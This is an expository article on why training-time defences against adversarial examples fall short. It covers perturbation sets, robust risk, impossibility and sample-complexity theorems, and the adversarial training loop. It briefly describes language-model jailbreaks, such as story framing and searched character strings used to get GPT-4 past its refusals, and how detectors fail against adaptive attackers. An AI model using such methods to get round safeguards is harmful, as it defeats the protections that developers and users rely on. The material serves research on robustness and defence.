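# Limits of training-time defences against adversarial examples

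## What would it mean to harden a model in advance?

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The model may be a classifier, which assigns each picture or file to one of a fixed list of categories, or a language model, which answers text with text. Developers usually work in two phases. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until they fit a large set of examples. The developers then freeze the parameters and use the model on new inputs. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gives a practical reason for the freeze: engineers can rigorously test a finished model, but they cannot verify in advance that further updates will keep it reliable. A training-time defence is a protection that developers fix before deployment and leave unchanged when inputs arrive.

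In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labelled correctly with 88 per cent confidence. The same classifier labelled the picture guacamole, with 99 per cent confidence, after its pixels were changed too slightly for a person to notice. The equivalent for language models is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Carlini's example was OpenAI's GPT-4, which refused to answer a direct question about wiping out humanity. Users could still get an answer by presenting the request as part of a story, or by adding a string of characters found by a search algorithm.

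Research on evading spam filters goes back to at least 2004, but the work on deep neural networks starts in December 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) reported that for every image they tried, on every network they studied, they could find a nearly identical image that the network got wrong. Many of these images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) published a one-step attack fast enough to supply attacked images during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017) framed the defender's goal as an optimisation problem and reached 46 per cent accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in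 ten categories. Many other defences failed as soon as outsiders tested them properly, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) set out rules for such tests. Carlini later said that the field had produced some 9,000 papers in ten years and that the best CIFAR-10 results had levelled off after 2020. Attention has since moved to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025, in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) judge that even the problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved, and that the language-model problem is harder to define, solve and evaluate.

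### Threat models and perturbation sets

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer the broad definition given above, which counts an input as adversarial because an adversary supplied it. Most image research uses a narrower definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a typical version, in which the attacker starts with a natural input that the network may well classify correctly and makes a mathematically very small change that produces a wrong output.

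A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, often no experiment could refute the claim. The attacker may want any error at all or a particular one; a malware writer, for example, only wants a scanner to classify the program as harmless. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because such secrets rarely last. Robustness should therefore be judged against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), attack success rates (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result) are also meaningful only under a defined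 threat model, and rates from different threat models are not directly comparable.

A perturbation set is the set of all altered versions of an input that the attacker may submit. A standard choice for images allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. Real attackers often have more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues order the possibilities from most to least constrained: changes that a person could not detect, changes that preserve the content, inputs that merely look unsuspicious, and inputs with no constraint. In their example, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. Viewers who want to see the fight will tolerate a cropped picture or a thick border, so the pirate's changes don't need to be invisible.

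Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-perturbation setting matches few real threats, but they defend its use because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under looser rules. Language models have no comparable restricted setting. Limiting the size of the change makes sense for an image classifier, because turning a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog is not an attack. But as Rando and colleagues observe, a harmful answer from a language model is wrong whatever the user typed, so researchers let the attacker type anything.

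### Ordinary risk and robust risk

Machine learning normally judges a model by its ordinary risk, the average loss over inputs drawn from the data it was built for. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its correct answer and L for the loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise in the simplest case:

ordinary risk = average over (x, y) of L(f(x), y)

Robust risk lets the attacker act before the model answers. If S(x) is the perturbation set around x, then

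robust risk = average over (x, y) of [ the largest value of L(f(x′), y) for any x′ in S(x) ]

Mądry and colleagues trained models by searching for the parameters that minimise the robust risk, with an inner search for the change to each input that maximises the loss. When the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk. It is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly after the attacker has altered them.

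Researchers usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so they bound it. An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum loss, and a certificate proves an upper bound. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that these two kinds of evidence are unequal, because an attack may fail either because the model is robust or because the search missed a better perturbation.

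Robust risk also understates the threat, because the attacker is assumed to choose only the worst change to a randomly drawn input. Goodfellow notes that a real attacker can often choose the input too. Against a frozen classifier that errs on 2 per cent of ordinary pictures, the attacker needs about fifty tries on average to find a mistake, and can then submit that picture indefinitely.

### Why small changes add up

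For a linear model the inner maximum has an exact value, and the arithmetic shows why invisible changes can do so much. Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and answers "cat" if the total exceeds a threshold. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that the attacker may move each value by 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range from dark to bright. Moving one value changes the score by about 0.0003. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can push all the values in whichever direction lowers the score:

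3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

No single change is visible, but together they lower the score by 0.96, so the model no longer classifies a picture as a cat if it cleared the threshold by less than that. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift the score by less than 0.02, so a model can do well on noisy pictures and still be fooled by an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the damage from a perturbation grows in proportion to the number of input values, even if the largest change to any one value stays the same. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. A perturbation that left the digits readable raised the error rate to 99 per cent. Deep networks are not linear, but the researchers proposed that common designs behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly, and their one-step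 attack made one deep network misread 89.4 per cent of the attacked digits. This result supports their explanation but does not settle it, and Rando and colleagues write that the field still struggles to fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist.

### Fixing the correct answer

Both risk formulas contain the correct answer, y. Robust risk keeps y the same across the whole perturbation set, which assumes that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that this assumption fails on handwritten digits, the most studied data. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, which is within a perturbation set of a commonly reported size. Robust risk counts a model that still answers "3" as correct, even though the picture now shows a 5.

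They then tested a model with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer. The proof covered 87 per cent of the test digits, for changes of up to 0.4 in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's labels matched those of human labellers for 60 per cent of the digits altered within that limit by an algorithm, and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even where people no longer thought it was correct.

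Tramèr and colleagues replace the fixed label with a labelling oracle, an imagined function that gives every possible input its true label or marks it as meaningless. A robust classifier is one that agrees with the oracle wherever the oracle gives a label. Nobody has this function, and a better measure of similarity cannot easily replace it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always respects the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

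"Robust to all future inputs" has no meaning until somebody has fixed the correct answer to each input. For digits, a panel of people can do this, at least where they agree. It is much harder for language models, because "harmful" has no formal definition. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that human raters disagree about harm, and that some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure even though some developers never trained their models to avoid it. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack. If a user types a harmful sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but Rando and colleagues see no meaningful new vulnerability in that. Most evaluators now use a second language model to judge outputs, so its judgements, including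 the mistaken ones, become the working definition of the correct answer.

### Who moves first

Even when the correct answers are settled, the outcome depends on whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this matters, using three points on a line. Half of all inputs are at 0, and their correct label is "minus". A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and their correct label is "plus". The attacker may move any input by at most 1. The defender must choose between rule A, which labels inputs "plus" only to the left of −½, and rule B, which labels them "plus" only to the right of ½. With no attacker, each rule mislabels a quarter of the inputs.

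If the defender commits to rule A, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0. The inputs at 1 were wrong already, so the risk is now 1: every answer is an error. Rule B fails in mirror image. Now let the attacker commit first, and send everything at 0 to 1. The defender sees this and picks rule A, which correctly answers "minus" there, and the risk falls to ½. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin between the rules for each input, and the attacker knows the odds but not the result, the risk is ¾. (The exact figures depend on the defender having only these two rules. A rule that always answered "plus" would err half the time whatever the attacker did.)

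Moving second instead of first never raises the lowest risk a defender can secure. Meunier and colleagues also prove that the gap closes if both sides may randomise, so the disadvantage of moving first comes from being predictable. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) had reached the related result that, if attackers are penalised for each change they make, no deterministic classifier is more robust than all others against every possible attack.

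A training-time defence is fixed before the attacker acts, so a single model has to withstand every later attack. A defence that acts after the attack can respond to each one differently, but it keeps this advantage only until the attacker adapts. Gilmer and colleagues note that statistical detectors could identify adversarial images while the method of producing them stayed fixed, but many failed once attackers took the detectors into account.

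### Goals, approaches and yardsticks

How much a first mover has to anticipate depends on the goal, and Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate three that the literature often runs together:

- **One known attack type.** The defender knows the perturbation set that the attacker will use, for instance all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and trains for it.
- **Several known types.** The defender has a list, say small pixel changes, rotations and colour shifts, and wants one model that withstands everything on it.
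- **Unforeseen types.** The attacker uses a kind of change that played no part in the design of the defence, perhaps because nobody had described it yet.

Most published defences target a single known type of attack, and an attacker can get round them by switching to another. Dai and colleagues think it unlikely that any single model will be reasonably robust to all current and future types, and they want defences to include a way of recovering quickly after a new attack succeeds.

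The four broad ways to defend a model differ in what the defender settles before an attack. With a fixed model, the developers settle everything in training, which may include attacked inputs, and then use the same parameters for every input. A response table is also prepared before the attack, but it can store a separate fixed response for each known input or attack pattern. A detect-then-respond defence first flags a suspected attack and then refuses, blocks, corrects or updates, so it works only if it detects the attack. Continuous adjustment changes the model or its processing as a precaution, without waiting to detect an attack. Goodfellow recommends this direction, arguing that an attacker cannot keep exploiting the same mistake in a model that keeps changing.

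Defences can be compared on robustness, burden and coverage. Robustness is measured by robust accuracy or attack success rate under a stated threat model. Burden includes the computation for training and for each input, the labour of upkeep, and the harm to honest users, who would get no use from a language model that stayed safe by refusing every request. Coverage is the share of possible attack types against which the defence works. A defence that stops one type of attack almost completely and no others can have high robustness but low coverage. Coverage is the hardest to measure because nobody can list the attack types that do not exist yet. Researchers instead use a list of known types and keep some of them out of training to stand in for unknown ones.

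## Does mathematics rule out a model that resists every attack?

Because a proof can cover a whole perturbation set, theorists have asked whether a robust model can exist and, if so, how many training examples, how many parameters and how much computation it would need. Their theorems rule out a robust model for some idealised kinds of data, but not for real photographs. The theorems showing that a robust model is possible assume that the developers know the perturbation set before training starts.

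### Why high dimensions favour the attacker

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves the best-known impossibility theorem. The proof relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half the space.

The unit sphere, the set of all points at distance 1 from a centre, shows how this happens. Write d for the number of values in an input, so that d = 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d, or 0.018. Now cut the sphere in half where the first coordinate is zero. A point on the positive side can be 0.1 away from the negative half only if its first coordinate is more than five times the typical size, and almost no points have one that large. In general, the share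 of the sphere that lies farther than ε from a half sphere is at most

√(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1.3 in ten million. A distance of 0.1 is short, since two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.6 apart along the surface.

Other shapes give the attacker at least as much. By a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, a half sphere gains less than any other region of the same size when one adds everything within ε of it. So all but roughly one point in ten million lie within 0.1 of any region that fills half the sphere. The theorem then follows in four steps:

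1. A classifier divides the sphere into one region per label. Pick a class, say "cat", whose region fills at most half the sphere. With two or more classes there is always one.
2. Everything outside the cat region fills at least half the sphere, so nearly every point lies within ε of a point that the classifier does not call a cat.
3. A cat picture is safe only if it lies inside the cat region and farther than ε from everything outside it. Safe points therefore cover at most the tiny share above.
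4. Let V be the highest density that cat pictures reach anywhere on the sphere, compared with an even spread. The probability that a random cat picture is safe is at most V times the safe share.

A random cat picture is therefore already misclassified, or open to an attack of size ε, with probability at least

1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

If cat pictures are spread evenly over the sphere, V is 1 and only about one picture in ten million is safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so neither better training nor a larger network can help. But it assumes a particular distance and a limit ε, a classifier that labels every point, and a V that is not enormous.

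The theorem also keeps the original label fixed, even when the true label changes. If two evenly spread classes fill the sphere, nearly every cat picture lies within 0.1 of a picture that really shows something else, so even a perfect classifier counts as vulnerable. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) avoids this problem by giving each class its own sphere, one inside the other, so that moving along a sphere never changes the true label. The ordinary error rate then limits how far most points can be from an error. By the same isoperimetric inequality, a model that errs on 1 per cent of an evenly filled sphere in 3,072 dimensions leaves half of all points within about 0.04 of an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles that distance. The paper concluded that such results would not make defence impossible, but that success would require models that generalise better.

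Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so real images lie in a cube, not a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for the cube. Its lower bound on the probability, with a misprint later corrected, is 1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class and ε is the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes). The same formula covers an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to ε. At the usual limit of 8/255, however, the subtracted term is about 5 even for an evenly spread class, so the bound is about −4 and guarantees nothing.

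### What if real pictures are localised?

Even on the sphere, the theorem depends heavily on V. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the bound drops to zero once V passes about 7.4 million, which takes very little structure in the data. If the members of a class agree in the signs of 23 of their 3,072 coordinates and are otherwise spread evenly, they occupy one part in 2²³ of the sphere, and V is about 8.4 million. Doubling ε to 0.2 makes the bound positive again, but agreement on 90 signs returns it to zero. Shafahi and colleagues list highly concentrated data among the ways to escape their theorem. Another is to let the classifier answer "don't know", although an attacker could then push ordinary pictures into that answer.

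Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist, given a Euclidean limit ε on the attacker's changes. At least one class must be localised: nearly all of its probability must fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as d grows. The reason is that safe pictures lie deeper than ε inside the region with their label, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. If you shave 1 per cent off the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, about four parts in a hundred trillion of its volume remain. (A classifier that always gives the same answer escapes the requirement, because its region is the whole space.)

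A robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and rarely falls within 2ε of another's. It labels everything within ε of the cat region "cat", and likewise for the other classes. Localisation alone is not enough, since two classes could crowd into the same small region. Pal and colleagues give an example on the sphere, where one class lies in a cap of radius 0.1, with a density that grows without limit towards the centre, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. A flat cut along the edge of the cap is robust. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can flip only the tenth of the small class nearest the edge, and almost none of the large class, because most of it lies nearly a quarter turn away. The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for finding it.

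Whether photographs meet these conditions is an empirical question. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between differently labelled pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The closest such pair among the CIFAR-10 training images differs by 0.212. The paper also proves that if the gap between whole classes is at least twice the amount by which an attacker may change each value, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and fully robust. For an attacker limited to 0.031, a gap of 0.062 would be enough. But the measurements cover only a sample of 50,000 pictures. Even random points tend to be far apart in 3,072 dimensions, so a wide gap between these pictures is weak evidence of a gap between the classes they came from.

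*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026) measured localisation directly, using photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures that a classifier had to sort by the program that made them. The researchers expanded each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, crops and similar changes, then fitted a box around them along the directions in which the class varies. At 96 by 96 pixels, the box for an average class of seeds had a volume of roughly 10 to the power −35,000, where the whole cube has volume 1. The volume also shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. With densities that high, the cube theorem gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative. The box is only a rough stand-in for the true class, because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred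 originals. The researchers also consider it generally intractable to check whether real image classes are well separated.

The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't apply to these images, but the networks were still easy to fool. The same team trained 192 networks at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, some with defences such as adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). For the most robust network at each resolution, they recorded the mean squared pixel change that let an attacker succeed on 90 per cent of the pictures. From the lowest resolution to the highest, this change fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated pictures.

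Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause this trend. One reason to suspect the networks is that a defender could shrink each large picture to 64 by 64 pixels by averaging and give it to the low-resolution model. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the attacker would need at least as large a change as when attacking the low-resolution model directly, though the defender would have to accept that model's lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Shafahi and colleagues had found something similar with handwritten digits. When they enlarged the digits by repeating each pixel, ordinary networks became easier to fool, although the best per-pixel robustness that any classifier could reach stayed the same.

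In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) shows that the weakness can come from the network itself. For several common designs with random weights, any given input almost certainly has a nearby input that reverses the sign of the output. In the simplest designs, the required change is of order 1/√d of the input's length. The proof applies concentration to the random weights rather than the data, so localised data give no protection. The result covers only untrained networks, and training might remove the weakness.

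### How many examples does robustness take?

Even where a robust classifier exists, training has to find it from a limited number of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used a simple kind of data to show that this can take far more examples than ordinary learning. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. Class +1 is centred on θ, an unknown list of d numbers of typical size 1, and class −1 is centred on −θ. An input is its class centre plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in every value, with a spread σ of order d^¼. For 3,072 values, d^¼ is about 7.4, so the noise in any single value can be much larger than the signal.

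One example is enough for ordinary learning. Multiplying the example by its label gives the weights of a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1 per cent, because the signal adds up over thousands of values while the noise mostly cancels.

Now let an attacker change every value by up to ε, a limit that the learner knows. The weights from one example consist mostly of noise, with a typical size of σ. As with the linear cat classifier, the attacker's small changes add up, here to about ε × σ × d, whereas the signal amounts to only about d. So the attacker wins once ε × σ is much above 1. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and the defender is safe when ε × σ/√n falls below about 1. That gives

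n of order ε² × σ², which is ε² × √d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough and that, up to a factor of log d, no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer. Below that number, the expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. If ε stays constant, the gap between robust and ordinary learning grows like √d, up to constant factors. The value of √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

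The number of extra training examples that robust learning needs depends on the kind of data. In the paper's second case, every value is either +1 or −1, and ordinary learning again needs one training example. Robust learning also needs only one if the learner rounds each value to the nearer of the two before classifying, which removes the attacker's changes. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robust training works so much better on them. Schmidt and colleagues also trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. It learned to classify almost all of them correctly, but only 47 per cent of attacked test images. Too little data would produce such a gap, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

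Another branch of theory makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. It measures the richness of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, v, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, v equals the input dimension, d. If the family contains a perfect classifier, ordinary learning needs on the order of v/α examples in the worst case to reach an error rate α.

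Until 2026, the best general bound on the number of examples needed for robust learning grew exponentially with v. In August 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced it to order v/α for families that contain a perfectly robust classifier. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same bound. It also showed that, for families without a perfectly robust classifier, order v/α² examples bring the learner within α of the family's best robust error. Both bounds match those for ordinary learning, so when nothing is assumed about the data distribution, robustness increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

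Both methods train many classifiers robustly on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Each classifier may have a weak spot near almost every input, but the weak spots differ, so only a few classifiers get any particular altered input wrong and the vote is correct. The vote is essential because, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019, for some very simple families no method that outputs a single member of the family can learn robustly.

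These bounds are compatible with the Gaussian example because they compare worst cases. For linear classifiers in 3,072 dimensions and an error rate of 1 per cent, the worst case is of the order of 300,000 examples, with or without an attacker. On the Gaussian data, one example suffices for ordinary learning, and robust learning takes on the order of 55 × ε² examples. Robustness can therefore multiply the number of examples needed for one kind of data while the total stays far below the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge that robust learning does need more data on specific distributions. Their theorem means that it never needs more than the ordinary worst-case amount, which may still be more than the developers have.

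### How large does the model have to be?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a minimum number of parameters. Their measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which the model's output can change as its input moves a given Euclidean distance. A small L means that small changes have small effects everywhere. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples closely, the law is, up to logarithmic and constant factors,

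L ≥ √(n × d / p)

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 154 million. About n parameters are generally enough to fit n examples, but with 50,000 parameters L is at least about 55. The output can then swing from −1 to +1 somewhere over a distance of 0.04, when a typical input has length 1. With ten million parameters the minimum L is about 4, and lowering it to 1 takes about 154 million parameters. Fitting the data smoothly therefore needs d times as many parameters as just fitting it.

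The proof uses the same concentration as the impossibility theorem. On concentrated data a smooth function is nearly constant, so it is unlikely to match labels that are partly random. For a single function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which is the law in another form. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a model with n × (d + 1) parameters can store every training example and place a smooth bump of the right height on each.

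The law assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large, that the labels contain some noise, and that the model fits the data more closely than the noise warrants. A developer can avoid the conclusion by stopping training earlier. The law also assumes that the data are strongly concentrated. Under a weaker form of concentration, Bubeck and Sellke's argument gives a requirement of only n × √d parameters, about 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the full requirement still holds under weaker concentration as long as the parameters do not greatly outnumber the examples. For much larger models, the requirement does fall for some data. With no concentration assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that about n parameters may be enough.

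Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to real data, in a comparison they call highly speculative. Pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so they replaced d with a much smaller effective dimension. For handwritten digits, the law then predicts between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, networks became robust with between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, the prediction was 10 to 100 billion, at a time when the networks trained robustly on it had at most about one billion. Size alone does not guarantee robustness, because the law only sets a minimum for fitting the training examples smoothly, and a model that fits them smoothly can still misclassify new pictures.

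### When a robust classifier exists but nobody can find it

Even with enough data and a large enough model, one still has to compute the right parameters. Daniely mentions an earlier paper by Bubeck and other colleagues on cases where robust training takes more computation than ordinary training. Pal and colleagues stress that their existence theorem doesn't contradict such hardness results.

Cryptography gives a simple way to build a task for which a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. Suppose that the first value of every input is +0.1 or −0.1 and gives the label. All the other values are +1 or −1, and together they determine the label through a cipher with a secret key. A classifier trained in the ordinary way quickly learns to use the first value and makes no errors. But an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.1 can set the first value to zero, and the classifier can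 then do no better than guess. A robust classifier exists because a change of 0.1 cannot disguise a +1 as a −1, so anyone with the key can still recover the label from the other values. A moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify the key. However, finding a robust classifier efficiently would amount to breaking the cipher, so if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can find one, even if it knows exactly which changes the attacker may make.

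Natural data probably do not hide their labels in this way, but robust training faces computational obstacles on less artificial tasks too. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that even computing a network's robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast in the worst case. Montasser also found that a learner that needs little data may still need a lot of computation. For some families of classifiers, a learner that uses robust training as a subroutine must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, however many examples it has. With v = 10 that is 2,047 runs, and with v = 20 about two million. Many natural families require fewer runs, and for linear classifiers the voting method needs only on the order of v.

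*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) proved that for one broad class of problems, making a classifier robust adds almost no computing time. The proof assumes that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and that the learner is given r, the greatest Euclidean distance the attacker can move an input. The benchmark is the most accurate classifier for which the probability that an input lies within any distance s of the boundary is at most K × s, for some fixed number K. Older algorithms could match the benchmark's accuracy, but the classifiers they produced could be fragile. The new algorithm comes within α of the benchmark's error rate and guarantees that the fraction of inputs within distance r of its classifier's boundary is at most a constant times K × r.

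Lange and colleagues fit a polynomial score to the data and try to keep it from varying much within distance r of each input. Computing its exact highest and lowest values within that distance is NP-hard, so they bound them instead. They add a variable to the polynomial for the attacker's reach, and require the score to rise at least as fast along this variable as in any direction of the input. Increasing the reach by r then raises the score at least as much as any move of length r could, which gives an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. The same method gives a lower limit. The algorithm makes the gap between these limits small on average, then picks a random cut-off to turn scores into labels.

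When K × r is no larger than about α, the running time is d to a power of roughly K²/α². This nearly matches a lower bound for ordinary learning by algorithms that use the data only through averages. The algorithm is efficient in the theoretical sense that its running time is polynomial in d when K and α are fixed. But with K = 1, α = 0.1 and d = 3,072 values per input, the formula gives about 3,072¹⁰⁰ steps, which is more than 10³⁰⁰. The theorem is evidence that robustness need not make learning harder on such data, but the algorithm is too slow to run on photographs.

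### The perturbation set has to be known

Lange and colleagues' algorithm takes the radius r as an input, and the learner in the Gaussian example knows ε. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem holds for every perturbation set, but only one at a time, and the learner has to know which one applies because robust training searches that set for the worst version of each example. A learner that trains for small pixel changes gets no guarantee against rotations. Developers could merge all the sets they know of into one, although increasing resistance to one type of attack can reduce resistance to another. The guarantee would then be relative to the family's best classifier against the merged set, which might be a poor classifier.

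Theorists have partly relaxed this assumption. Montasser discusses learners that have no description of the perturbation set but can consult a perfect attacker during training. Given a classifier and an example, this attacker returns a permitted change that fools the classifier whenever one exists. The voting method reduces the number of consultations such a learner needs from exponential to polynomial in v and a related measure of the family's richness, but that number is also multiplied by a third measure, which can be infinite even for simple families. This approach would protect a deployed model against unforeseen attacks only if the attacker consulted in training could already make every kind of change that real attackers will use later.

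## How robust does training make a model against the attack it trained on?

A training-time defence is most likely to work when the developers know the perturbation set before training and the attacker stays inside it. Adversarial training is the leading method for this case. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, the best models still misclassify about a quarter of the attacked test images.

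### The training loop

Adversarial training searches for the parameters that minimise the robust risk, which is the average of the loss L after the worst permitted change δ to each picture x. The set S of permitted changes contains every change of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Training needs a smooth loss, so developers replace the simple error count with a quantity that falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct label. For each small batch of training pictures, the algorithm then works as follows:

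1. Start from a random change δ₀ inside S.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss, then cut back any total change that exceeds the limit: δₜ = proj_S( δₜ₋₁ + α × sign(gradient of L at x + δₜ₋₁) ).
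4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually ten times in all.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked pictures with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers it.

Steps 1 to 4 are the inner search, which is called projected gradient descent (PGD) even though it increases the loss here. A common step size is 2/255. Suppose the change to one pixel value starts at +3/255 and the loss keeps rising as the pixel gets brighter. Two steps take the change to +7/255. A third would take it to +9/255, so the projection returns it to +8/255. Ten steps can cover 20/255, which is more than the full range from −8/255 to +8/255, so the search can reach either limit from any starting point. It may still stop at a change that is only a local maximum of the loss.

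The inner search takes most of the compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this compute in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on the batch. An ordinary training update takes about three passes, one to get the answers and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the parameters. A step of the inner search takes about two, because it needs only the gradient for the pixels, so ten steps take 20. The paper's version of adversarial training uses a loss called TRADES, which balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked pictures. It adds one pass to the attack and brings the final update to six. The total is 27 passes, nine times as many as an ordinary update. The four ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used only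 three inner steps, which would reduce the same count to 13.

### Why the attacks have to be fresh

Training on a fixed stock of attacked pictures takes less computation than generating new ones throughout training, but it works badly, as the linear cat classifier from the first section shows. An attacker who knows the signs of the classifier's weights can lower its score by 0.96. If developers train it on a fixed stock of pictures attacked in this way, training can make those pictures harmless by finding weights of the same size whose signs match the old ones in only half the positions. The stored changes then cancel out and leave the score unchanged. But an attacker who knows the new signs can again lower the score by 0.96.

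If the algorithm attacks a linear classifier's current weights at every update, changing the signs of the weights no longer helps. The loss on attacked pictures falls only if the classifier separates the classes by a wider margin relative to the total size of its weights, which is what robustness means for such a model. Similarly, in a deep network, if the inner search finds the change to a picture that raises the loss most, then under mild conditions a small weight update that lowers the loss on that attacked picture also lowers the worst-case loss.

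That guarantee depends on the strength of the inner search. Some developers save computation by taking a single large step, which finds the worst change only if the loss is nearly linear across the permitted range. Training can then lower the measured loss by making the model less linear, so that the single step misses the damaging changes. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the simplest one-step method, with a limit of 12/255, produced a network that classified 80 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The developers could not have detected the failure from that figure, but the network's robust accuracy was 0 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

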